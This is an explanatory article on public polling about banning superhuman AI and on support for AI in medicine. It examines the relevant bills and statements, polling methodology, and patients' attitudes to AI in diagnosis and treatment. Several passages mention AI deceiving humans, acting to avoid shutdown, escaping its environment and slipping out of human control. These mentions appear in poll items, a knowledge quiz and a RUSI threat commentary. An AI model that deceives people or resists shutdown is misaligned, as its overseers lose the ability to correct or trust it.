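# Public opinion on banning superhuman AI and on using AI in medicine

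## What a ban with a medical exemption assumes about voters

Since 2025, campaigners and some American lawmakers have proposed banning artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability, while still allowing people to build and use more limited systems. They often cite medicine as an example of what should stay legal, including software that reads scans, helps doctors choose treatments or searches for new drugs. Some campaigners also say the public already wants both the ban and medical AI. Pollsters, most of them American, have asked enough questions since 2023 to test much of that claim.

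### The kinds of AI at issue

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as reading scans or predicting the shapes of proteins. General-purpose AI is a single system that does many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Pollsters first showed respondents definitions of two levels of AI ability, so the exact wording matters for interpreting their answers. The survey defined expert-level AI as AI that pursues complex goals on its own and performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. It defined superhuman AI as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks.

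Every level of AI, from narrow to superhuman, could do medical work. A program that looks for tumors in mammograms is narrow AI. The survey's list of things expert-level AI would do included diagnosing and treating patients as well as specialist doctors do. Respondents also had to rate possible benefits of superhuman AI, including an end to disease, aging and death.

A carve-out is an exemption written into a ban for a named kind of system or use. A medical carve-out matters only if a system has a medical use and would otherwise be banned. The mammogram program does not need one, because a ban on superhuman AI would not cover it. A drug company might, however, want to design molecules with a general-purpose model larger than the law allows. Exempting the model would let it exist, and its owner could then use it for other purposes, but banning it would deny patients any drugs that only that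 model could have found.

Most drafts now in circulation draw the line by ability or computing power. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms human thinking in most fields or tasks, or one that could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment and carry out the plan (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would also pause work on systems whose training takes 10^25 or more arithmetic operations until a new federal department has set rules. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But Sanders and Casar's summary from earlier that month, *The Ban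 Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists no exemption for medicine.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* presents a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. The treaty would restrict AI training by computing power, forbidding runs above 10^24 operations, requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaving smaller ones alone. People could keep using current AI, but Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would mean giving up beneficial capabilities. Neither the sponsors' summary nor the treaty's thresholds treat medicine as a separate category. Medical AI stays legal if it is small or weak enough to fall below the limit, and a large medical model gets no special treatment.

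### The October 2025 statement

The best-known call for a ban is a one-sentence statement that the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They would lift it only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build the technology "safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Soon after the launch, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, counted more than 50,000 signatures. Early signers included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

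This is a conditional ban, one that lasts until a stated test is met. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. The Sanders and Casar plan is different. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the prohibition on superintelligence would be permanent, and only the pause on other advanced systems would end. A voter who would allow superhuman AI once scientists had shown it to be safe agrees with the statement and disagrees with the bill. Polls do not always keep such voters apart from those who would never allow it: the institute's headline figure of 64% adds the two groups together, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* makes plain. (Transformer's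 publisher receives donations from the institute.)

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that the statement gave no detail on how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander defended it, arguing that a show of consensus can push people to work out the details. That may be a fair defense of an open letter, but citing public agreement with the letter is still a problem, because a person can endorse the statement without accepting any particular line between legal and illegal systems.

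The campaigners distinguished medical AI from the superintelligence they wanted to ban. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces the preamble, which contrasts AI tools that could improve health and prosperity with the companies' pursuit of superintelligence. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed, asked for "powerful AI tools that help cure diseases" and rejected "autonomous smarter-than-human machines". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, attributed the same distinction to the public. He said that many people want AI for medicine and science, and that the race toward smarter-than-human AI is "wildly out of step with what the public wants".

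The statement also gave voters a formal role. The signatories would keep the prohibition until the public accepted superhuman AI, even if scientists agreed that it was safe. They set no threshold for "strong" buy-in and didn't say how to measure it, so a referendum, a law or a series of polls might each qualify. The institute released a poll with the statement and cited it as evidence that buy-in was missing.

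Because the condition for lifting the prohibition is strong public buy-in, a confused or indifferent public would count against lifting it. But the same public would give lawmakers little reason to impose the prohibition in the first place. Backers who say that voters already agree with them therefore need evidence that voters actually prefer a prohibition, not just polls showing little enthusiasm for superhuman AI.

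### Five claims in one

The split, for short, is the pair of views that superhuman AI should be prohibited and medical AI allowed, held by the same person. To say that voters already hold the split is to make five claims at once, which the following sections test in turn:

1. A majority wants superhuman AI banned.
2. A majority wants AI used in medicine.
3. The same people want both.
4. They draw the line where a law would draw it.
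5. They prefer this arrangement to rival policies after hearing the other side.

An ordinary poll can measure the two majorities, but both questions need careful wording. A "ban" could be permanent or last only until someone proves the technology safe, and "medical AI" could mean anything from a program used in a drug laboratory to a chatbot that diagnoses patients.

The majority that wants a ban on superhuman AI and the majority that wants medical AI may not be the same people. If 60% of voters want the ban and 60% want medical AI, the share who want both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The minimum is 20% because the two shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of voters must be in both groups. To find the actual share, a pollster must ask the same respondents both questions and publish how many gave each combination of answers.

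Where people draw the line is harder to establish. Respondents in the Future of Life Institute survey were thinking of AI that beats the best humans at virtually everything. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, a much lower threshold that expert-level AI, including a machine doctor, would meet. The bill would also outlaw systems that show a single "precursor" trait. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile reading in a libertarian magazine, points out that one such trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that the sponsors have said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. If that reading is right, the bill would ban models already in use. Support for delaying superhuman AI doesn't show that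 people would give up current chatbots or the medical advice they get from them.

A person may accept a ban when it is the only policy offered but switch to compulsory safety testing when that is also an option. A forced choice between stated policies can detect this switch, unlike an agree/disagree item, which offers only one statement to accept or reject. Opposing arguments also matter, and the obvious one here is that a ban might delay cures.

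Any one of the five claims could be false on its own, and the consequences depend on which one it is. If people want both the ban and medical AI but would draw the line between banned and permitted AI elsewhere, the drafters can move it. If the ban and medical AI turn out to have different supporters, rewording the proposal won't produce a majority that wants both.

### Samples, weights and margins of error

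Most of the polls surveyed one or two thousand people, and how a pollster finds them matters at least as much as how many there are. In a probability sample, nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Pollsters for Fox News (2026) picked 1,002 registered voters at random from a national voter file and reached them by phone or text message. *Methodology and topline findings* (2025), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, drew its 1,005 adults from a standing probability-based panel run by the survey firm SSRS.

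An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that polls on AI, used such panels to survey 1,007 likely voters. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) used a mixed panel, recruited partly at random by postal address and text message and partly through online targeting.

Both kinds of sample tend to be unrepresentative, so pollsters weight them, counting some people's answers more heavily than others'. If people without a college degree are 60% of the population but only 400 of 1,000 respondents, each of them counts as one and a half people, and each of the 600 graduates counts as two-thirds of a person. The AI Policy Institute weighted its sample by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention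 checks. Weighting can correct an imbalance only in the traits the pollster uses and in traits correlated with them. If people who join survey panels are more comfortable with technology than neighbors of the same age, education and politics, the weighted result will still overrepresent their views.

The margin of error describes how far a result may stray from the population figure through the luck of the draw. At the usual 95% confidence level the simple formula is

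margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half, and pollsters normally quote that value, which works out at 0.98/√n. For 2,000 people this comes to ±2.2 percentage points, and for 1,007 people to ±3.1. The AI Policy Institute nevertheless reports ±4.2 for its 1,007.

Weighting is probably the reason. When some answers count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people, so it varies more by chance. Statisticians express this loss of precision as a design effect. For weighting alone, it is commonly approximated as the number of respondents times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. In the example with 400 non-graduates, the design effect is about 1.17, so the 1,000 respondents give the same precision as a simple random sample of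 about 857. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. This can be checked against the figures the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) publishes for its poll of 1,320 adults. The simple formula gives ±2.7, and multiplying that by the square root of the design effect, 1.67, gives the reported margin of about ±3.5. For the poll of 1,007, the reported margin implies a design effect of about 1.85, which is equivalent to a simple random sample of about 540 people. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), an online poll of almost the same size, has an even wider margin.

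| Poll | Respondents | Simple formula | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, fall 2025 | 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | 1,320 | ±2.7 | ±3.5 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, July 2025 | 1,005 | ±3.1 | ±3.5 |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 | ±3.1 | ±4.7 |

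The survey of 2,000 looks the most precise of the five partly because its reported margin of error doesn't account for the weighting of the sample. With Annenberg's design effect, the margin would be about ±2.8 percentage points. For opt-in panels, the calculation also assumes that volunteers, after weighting, answer as a random sample would, which nobody can verify from the poll alone.

Even a correct margin of error accounts only for chance in who was sampled. Question wording would affect the results just as much if a pollster interviewed every adult in the country. In the AI Policy Institute poll, support for a ban on AI more powerful than today's was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, a gap ten times the reported margin of error.

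## The case that voters want superhuman AI stopped until it is proven safe

The 63% support for a ban over no regulation is close to what other pollsters find when they ask about stopping superhuman AI without offering a milder policy. Most results since 2023 fall between 58% and 69%, across polls with different sponsors and wording, in both Britain and the United States. People who favor a ban argue that one badly written questionnaire can't explain such consistent results.

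### The backers' argument

The backers' first concern is that humans could lose control of superhuman AI. A guest commentary published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons. It argues that even with nuclear weapons under human command, the world has needed luck as well as statecraft to avoid catastrophe. Building superintelligence, it argues, would hand control of the most powerful weapon ever made to the weapon itself, and nobody should expect to be so lucky again. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office likewise presents the Sanders and Casar bill as a way to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control".

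Backers of a ban want the public to have a veto because the risk would fall on everyone, including people who never use AI. They also put the burden of proof on developers. Voters can ask for proof of safety without knowing how anyone would produce it, just as a patient who can't follow a clinical trial may still want a drug company to run one.

Polls matter to this argument because they suggest that AI companies are acting without the public's consent. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes "a clear disconnect" between the leading companies' stated mission and what Americans want. Backers also cite the range of people on their side. According to Hardin, the first signatories of the October 2025 statement included the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president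 Mary Robinson and five Nobel laureates.

### Polls from 2023 to summer 2025

In a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll, 63% of American voters said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, 16% said it should not and 21% were unsure. The institute also found that 72% preferred to slow AI down and 8% preferred to speed it up. When it asked a more detailed version of that question, support for slowing down stayed at 72%, while support for speeding up rose to 15%.

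The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes toward AI and its moral standing, asked about bans more directly in its 2023 survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). In the survey, 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause on AI development, which an open letter had demanded that spring. 63% supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centers big enough to train such systems. The pollsters didn't define terms like "artificial superintelligence" for respondents. The median respondent expected superintelligence within five years.

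The AIMS results need to be read with care because some respondents apparently agreed with whichever version of a question they saw, a tendency known as acquiescence. When asked about supporting government regulation that slows AI development, 71% supported it, but when asked about opposing it, 37% opposed it. These shares add up to 108%, which could not happen if everyone answered consistently. Acquiescence inflated the two results by a combined total of at least eight points, and by more if some respondents had no view. Subtracting eight points from the 63% support for a ban would reduce that majority to 55%.

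Between 70% and 72% of the same respondents also supported each of the proposed global bans on developing sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, compared with 63% for the ban on AI smarter than humans. Part of that 63% may therefore reflect a general dislike of strange technology. A supporter of the ban could fairly reply that such a dislike is still a preference voters are entitled to.

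British polls show similar results. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that promotes the use of data and AI, found that 21% of British adults thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 40% said they hadn't known that leading AI laboratories had this goal. The result is useful because the sponsor was not campaigning for a ban. But people can think a project is a bad idea without wanting to outlaw it, and the other 79% presumably include people with no opinion.

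ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned a more direct poll from YouGov in January 2025. *2025 Poll Results* (ControlAI, 2025) reports that 60% of respondents in Britain supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, 63% supported prohibiting AI that could repeatedly improve itself, and 75% supported prohibiting AI that could break out of the environment it runs in. British respondents seem readier to forbid a dangerous behavior than a level of intelligence. The report also found 73% support for halting the quick development of superintelligence, but that figure includes people who object to the speed and would accept the technology later. *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* (Perrigo, 2025) concluded that the public wanted far stricter rules than the British government did.

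That summer the polling company Verasight paid for its own survey of 1,509 American adults. The company told respondents that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 36% strongly favored the pause, 31% somewhat favored it, 11% somewhat opposed it, 5% strongly opposed it and 17% were not sure. Mentioning experts probably raised support, and respondents heard no argument against a pause. Still, strong supporters outnumbered strong opponents by about seven to one. The pause would end once Congress passed stronger rules, even if nobody had proved the systems safe, so a voter could support it and still reject the October 2025 statement.

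### The Future of Life Institute survey

The survey that the Future of Life Institute released with that statement is more detailed than any of these. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, ran it online from September 29 to October 5, 2025, recruiting 2,000 adults by text message and through a survey panel. The firm says it selected all of them at random, but it can only have chosen the panel respondents at random from the panel's members.

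Respondents also learned from the definitions that companies were trying to build both levels of AI and that people disagreed about whether anyone should. They then rated reasons for and against, including six benefits and six risks of superhuman AI. In the published report, the question about whether to develop the technology comes after these ratings. If the questionnaire followed the same order, respondents considered those benefits and risks before they took a position.

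In the ratings, 66% said possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, 66% said the same about AI systems becoming impossible to control, and 65% about power concentrating in the hands of whoever creates the technology. Majorities also rated the promised benefits as good reasons to build it, so the caution in their final answers doesn't come from seeing no benefits. Thinking about extinction first may have pushed some people toward a ban, but it probably didn't create the majority, because the AIMS pollsters had found 63% support for a ban in 2023 without defining superintelligence.

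The table below shows the positions respondents could take on the final question. The institute and its pollster count the first two as "not bought in" and the last two as "bought in", with an "ambiguous" group in between.

| Position | Superhuman AI | Expert-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | 17% |
| Develop it only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe | 34% | 40% |
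| Ambiguous | 16% | 22% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% | about 12% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 4% |

The figures for normal business processes come from subtracting the 5% from the "bought in" totals of 16% and 17%. Bryson Gillette's executive summary gives a lower total for expert-level AI, just under one in ten, but the firm's breakdown by respondents' knowledge of AI averages 17%.

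The first two rows add up to the headline figure of 64%. A campaign for an immediate halt can fairly count both groups, because both want developers to stop now. But only 34% chose the October statement's position, and nearly as many rejected superhuman AI regardless of the evidence on safety.

The Future of Life Institute also describes the result a little more favorably than its pollster, Bryson Gillette, does. In its summary, the institute says the 64% want development to wait for "scientific agreement" that superhuman AI is safe and controllable, or not to happen at all. In its own summary, Bryson Gillette says people want to wait for confirmation of safety and doesn't mention scientists. This matters because the October statement would lift its prohibition only after broad scientific agreement, while a respondent might have accepted a certificate from a regulator or even from the company.

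The 34% did not necessarily want a law against development either. They said when AI should be built, and compulsory testing or licensing might satisfy many of them. The institute's title includes the phrase "Regulation (or Prohibition)", which covers both possibilities.

Fifty-seven percent wanted expert-level AI never developed or held back until someone had confirmed its safety. Most of them felt the same way about superhuman AI. Only 18% of those who would ban superhuman AI or hold it back were more permissive about expert-level AI, so up to 82% of that group, or about half of all adults, would ban or hold back both. Responses differed most in the share who would never allow the technology, which was 30% for superhuman AI and 17% for expert-level AI.

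### The 95% slogan

Campaigners cite a larger figure from the same question, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." The 95% includes every respondent except the 5% who wanted superhuman AI developed as quickly as possible.

The subtraction behind the slogan is correct, but someone who didn't choose the fastest option doesn't necessarily oppose a race. The 95% includes the about 11% who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. Competition is a normal business process, and some of these people may be content with what the companies are doing now. The 95% also includes the 16% in the ambiguous group and the 4% who fit none of the main categories. Together these three groups make up almost a third of the 95%.

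The institute defends its reading by calling the 5% the only supporters of the "status quo of fast, unregulated development". That is hard to accept, because when another question let respondents support or oppose each of several approaches separately, 39% of daily AI users and 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development. People who have to pick one position may pass over the most extreme one even if they would tolerate it. The survey supports saying that about two-thirds of adults would hold superhuman AI back under present conditions, and that very few name maximum speed as their first choice.

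### Polls in 2026

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked 1,004 likely voters whether they agreed with a nearly word-for-word version of the October statement that kept its two conditions, scientific consensus and strong public support. Of the respondents, 45% strongly agreed, 24% somewhat agreed, 24% were not sure, 7% somewhat disagreed and 2% strongly disagreed.

Respondents agreed with the prohibition on superintelligence by 69% to 9%, but they also agreed readily with other principles in the same questionnaire. Just before that question, they had chosen between six pairs of statements, with the first in each pair calling for tighter control or accountability and the second for more freedom. They then rated a series of principles about keeping humans in charge. 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and the same share supported requiring shutdown mechanisms.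 76% supported a ban on AI designed to copy itself, improve itself, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The prohibition on superintelligence had less support than any of these and the most undecided respondents. These differences suggest that voters did tell the principles apart, which supports the backers' case, but about a quarter took no side on the prohibition.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill, and found 68% in support and 25% opposed. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the results in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), a week after Sanders and Casar announced the bill. In the site's paraphrase, the question covered both a temporary pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on developing superintelligent programs. The article lists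 no sponsor for the poll.

The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, and 68% of voters supported it, yet only 30% of adults in the 2025 survey, a year earlier, had said that superhuman AI should never be developed. Many voters who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe may have preferred this bill to nothing. That is a likelier explanation than a 38-point shift in opinion in one year, which would be extraordinary. Others may have liked the temporary pause and accepted the permanent ban because they had to give one answer on both. The result is therefore good evidence that voters want AI developers stopped for now, but little evidence of whether they want superintelligence banned forever.

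Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic the day before Data for Progress released its poll results, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The pollster had probably finished most of its interviews by then, so publicity about his resignation can't explain much of the result.

Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters on the subject again at the end of September 2026. It described superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% is the lowest level of opposition in any of the American polls, perhaps because the question was about companies. It could include voters who want a government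 or an international laboratory to build superintelligence, and leave out voters who trust companies to build it safely under supervision. Opposing companies building it is also a weaker position than wanting Congress to make it a crime.

A poll from the same month by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Eight in ten thought the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% had said that AI was developing too fast, 30% that the pace was fine and 2.5% that it was too slow. Different organizations ran the two polls, so some of the 15-point rise may come from differences in their methods.

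Support for banning superhuman AI shows no comparable rise. It was 63% in both 2023 polls and between 58% and 69% in the 2026 polls, though no pollster repeated a question exactly. Backers of a ban see this as a sign of settled opinion, because support has held through three years of rapid progress in AI. But it might also mean that people are reacting more to words like "superintelligence" and "control" than to anything AI can do.

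Organizations that already wanted a ban or stricter rules sponsored most of the polls that asked about an outright ban. Surveys from less committed sponsors, such as Verasight, AP-NORC and the Center for Data Innovation, found the same unease, but they asked about a pause, the pace of development and whether superintelligence was a good idea. Their results suggest that campaigners did not invent the public's caution, but they can't confirm the exact level of support for a ban.

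### Who supports a ban

Support crosses party lines more than on most American political questions. Common Dreams reports that 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and third-party voters and 63% of Republicans backed the Sanders and Casar bill in the Data for Progress poll. If each group had about 430 respondents, the margin of error on the nine-point gap between Democrats and Republicans would be about six points before weighting. The gap is probably real, but a clear majority of Republicans still supported a bill from two politicians on the left.

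In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, people who would hold superhuman AI back had much the same politics as adults overall. Other respondents were more divided by party. Of the 16% who wanted superhuman AI developed quickly or through normal business processes, 47% were Republicans, while the group classed as ambiguous leaned Democratic.

Sex made a larger difference. Women were 55% of those who would hold superhuman AI back and 34% of those who wanted it developed. If women are about 51% of adults, this implies that majorities of both sexes would hold it back, roughly 69% of women and 59% of men, and that men were about twice as likely as women to want it built.

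Older people were more cautious too. Adults aged 55 and over made up 45% of those who would hold superhuman AI back, while adults under 35 made up 39% of those who wanted it developed. People who wanted it developed were also much more likely to work in technology, and 42% of them used AI tools every day. Among those who would hold it back, 27% had never used AI tools.

Respondents who knew more about AI were more likely to want superhuman AI held back. This is the backers' best reply to the objection, suggested by that last figure, that people want to ban what they don't know. Bryson Gillette asked respondents what AI can already do and grouped them by how many of 16 answers they got right. Among high scorers, 72% would hold superhuman AI back, compared with 64% of moderate scorers and 49% of low scorers. The gap was wider for expert-level AI, which 71% of high scorers and 45% of low scorers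 would hold back.

The test may favor people who want superhuman AI stopped, though. The abilities it covered included deceiving humans and acting to avoid shutdown, and fewer than half of respondents judged either correctly. Someone who knows that AI can already do these things tends to score higher and also has a particular reason to fear stronger systems. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert leaned toward development and made up 36% of those who wanted superhuman AI developed. Some surely overrate themselves, but others build or use AI for a living and may know things that a quiz about its abilities doesn't measure.

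## How far the public supports AI in drug research, diagnosis and treatment

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also claimed that many people want AI for medicine and science. Polls largely confirm this for laboratory research, but support falls as AI becomes more directly involved in patients' care. Most people accept AI that helps find new drugs or gives a doctor a second reading of a scan. Most Americans are uneasy about a doctor relying on AI to treat them, and seven in ten don't want it screening insurance claims.

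### Drug research and medical advances

Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, report that 66% of American adults thought AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines. The figure comes from a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel through random mailings. In the full results, 31% wanted AI to play a big role, 35% a small role and 18% no role, while 16% were not sure (Pew Research Center, 2025). Half the sample, 2,505 people, answered this question, so its margin of error is about ±2.3 percentage points, compared with ±1.6 for the whole survey.

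The low demand for AI to play a big role probably has little to do with medicine. Only 35% wanted it to play a big role in weather forecasting, where much less is at stake, and no area on the list scored higher. Developing medicines ranked just below weather forecasting and searching for financial crime and benefits fraud, but far above mental health support, where 11% wanted a big role for AI and 36% wanted none.

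Few people mention medicine unprompted when explaining why they think AI benefits society. Pew asked adults who rated AI's benefits for society as high to give their main reason, and 13% mentioned health, medicine or scientific research, while 41% said AI makes people more efficient. Only a quarter of adults rated the benefits as high, so those who mentioned medicine or science made up about 3% of all adults.

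AI research also needs patients' records, and British surveys have asked people about sharing them. *Most people support sharing health data for AI* (Say) reports that 75% of more than 7,000 British adults would share some personal health data to help develop AI for the National Health Service (NHS). Fewer would share particular kinds of data, such as eye health data (59%) or information tracked by a smartphone (47%). King's Health Partners (2026), a group of London hospitals and King's College London, worked with two research partners to poll 2,093 British adults in March 2026. 40% were comfortable with developers training AI on their NHS records if the data could not identify them, and 36% were uncomfortable. If the data could identify them, 33% were comfortable and 47% were uncomfortable.

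Quinnipiac University, which polls Americans by calling random phone numbers, has asked more broadly about AI's effect on medicine. Its *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 59% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm for "medical advances", and 24% expected more harm. When Quinnipiac asked about "health care" instead a year later, 43% expected more good and 45% more harm (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

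The new wording could explain much of the difference. "Medical advances" implies progress and suggests discoveries and cures, while "health care" also brings to mind waiting rooms, bills and insurance companies. But answers to two unchanged questions show that Americans had also become more negative about AI in general between the two polls.

| AI's effect on | More good / more harm, April 2025 | More good / more harm, March 2026 |
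|---|---|---|
| Day-to-day life | 38% / 44% | 34% / 55% |
| Education | 32% / 54% | 27% / 64% |
| "Medical advances" (2025) or "health care" (2026) | 59% / 24% | 43% / 45% |

On the unchanged questions, the share expecting more good fell by four or five points and the share expecting more harm rose by ten or eleven. If views of medicine had moved by the same amount, a repeat of the 2025 question would have found about 54% expecting more good and 35% expecting more harm. The actual results differ from these estimates by roughly 11 points for good and 10 for harm, which the new wording might explain.

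This is only a rough estimate, because opinion of medical AI may have worsened faster or more slowly than opinion of AI in schools. To separate the effect of wording from the effect of time, a pollster would have to randomly split one sample and use a different phrase with each half. Without such a test, the two polls don't show that majority support for medical AI disappeared within a year.

Views differed widely by sex and income in both polls. In 2026, 51% of men and 35% of women expected AI to do more good than harm in health care. The share was 66% among people with household incomes above $200,000 and 34% among those with incomes below $50,000. In 2025, 68% of men and 50% of women expected AI to do more good than harm for medical advances.

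### Scans and diagnosis

In its 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University also asked people what they would prefer if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Of the respondents, 81% wanted a combination of AI and a human, 14% a human alone, and 3% AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, saw this as a sign of distrust in AI. That may be so, but some respondents may have thought that two readers would catch more than one. The combination was also the natural compromise between two extreme answers.

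The question relied on an assumption that many people don't believe. The Health Foundation, a British charity, surveyed 8,000 people aged 16 and over in the summer and early fall of 2025. Its *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports that 24% agreed that AI systems are more accurate than a doctor at diagnosing illness and 36% disagreed.

Support for AI in reading scans looks weaker when pollsters don't describe it as more accurate. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reports that more than half of the 3,488 American adults Pew surveyed in June 2026 were open to AI analyzing scans and lab results if a health professional supervised it. Respondents were warier of relying mainly on AI for a diagnosis.

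Quinnipiac's question also left open who would decide if the AI and the human disagreed. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, settled that point by offering five arrangements. They collected questionnaires from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. Patients were to suppose that AI and physicians were equally accurate, and they answered as follows:

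| Who makes the diagnosis | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 6.6% |
| Both, with physicians making the final decision | 72.9% |
| Both, with equal authority | 13.6% |
| Both, with AI making the final decision | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

About 80% wanted a physician to have the final say, and about 7% would have given it to AI. In the 2026 British poll by King's Health Partners, a similar share (7%) would follow an NHS-approved AI system if it disagreed with a doctor's diagnosis, because it might be more accurate, while 55% would want a second doctor to review the case first.

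Busch and colleagues surveyed volunteers, mostly in hospital waiting rooms and often in radiology departments, so the results don't represent the population of any country. They are still useful because the respondents were patients, many of them about to have a scan. Overall, 57.6% viewed AI in medicine positively and 9.9% negatively. 70% chose an AI whose reasoning they could follow over a more accurate one whose reasoning they couldn't.

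Smaller patient surveys mostly had similar results. *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (Maclean, Aniq and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 162 people attending London hospitals for scans in late 2023 and early 2024. Of these, 64% thought doctors and hospitals should use AI, but 71% wanted doctors to be responsible for decisions involving it. The review *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* covers nine studies that compared care by AI, by a physician and by both. Most patients preferred a physician who used AI for support.

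Two other surveys found less support. One of them, *Expectations and concerns of primary healthcare patients in rural areas*, covers villages and small towns in Poland. In it, 18% of patients wanted health care to adopt more AI and 58% were against it. Only 5.9% would fully trust an AI diagnosis even with a physician involved.

*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* reports an online survey that asked 524 American adults which approach to diagnosing a complex case they would trust most. Most (62.8%) chose a physician working alone, 26.7% chose a physician who made a diagnosis and then consulted AI for a second opinion, and 7.8% chose AI first with a physician checking.

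That 62.8% is much higher than the 14% in the Quinnipiac poll who wanted only a human to read their scans, but the two surveys asked different things. The online survey asked about complex diagnoses, which involve more judgment than reading a scan, and Quinnipiac told people to assume the AI was better. A person can also trust an unaided doctor most and still want a computer to check the scan. The share of people who would keep AI out of diagnosis therefore depends heavily on the task and on what the pollster tells them about accuracy. In every survey that offered the choice, few respondents would let AI overrule a doctor.

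### Treatment and a patient's own care

In December 2022, Pew first asked Americans how they felt about AI in their own care. Of the 11,004 adults surveyed, 60% would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for tasks like diagnosing disease and recommending treatments, and only 38% thought this would improve health outcomes (Advisory Board, 2023).

Support for AI in medicine varied widely by use. The Pew Research Center found that 65% of respondents would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening, but 59% wouldn't want AI-powered robots used in their own surgery. Two-thirds didn't want AI to help decide how much pain medication they got. This may be because a doctor can check a screening result before anything happens to the patient, whereas surgery and pain medication affect the patient directly.

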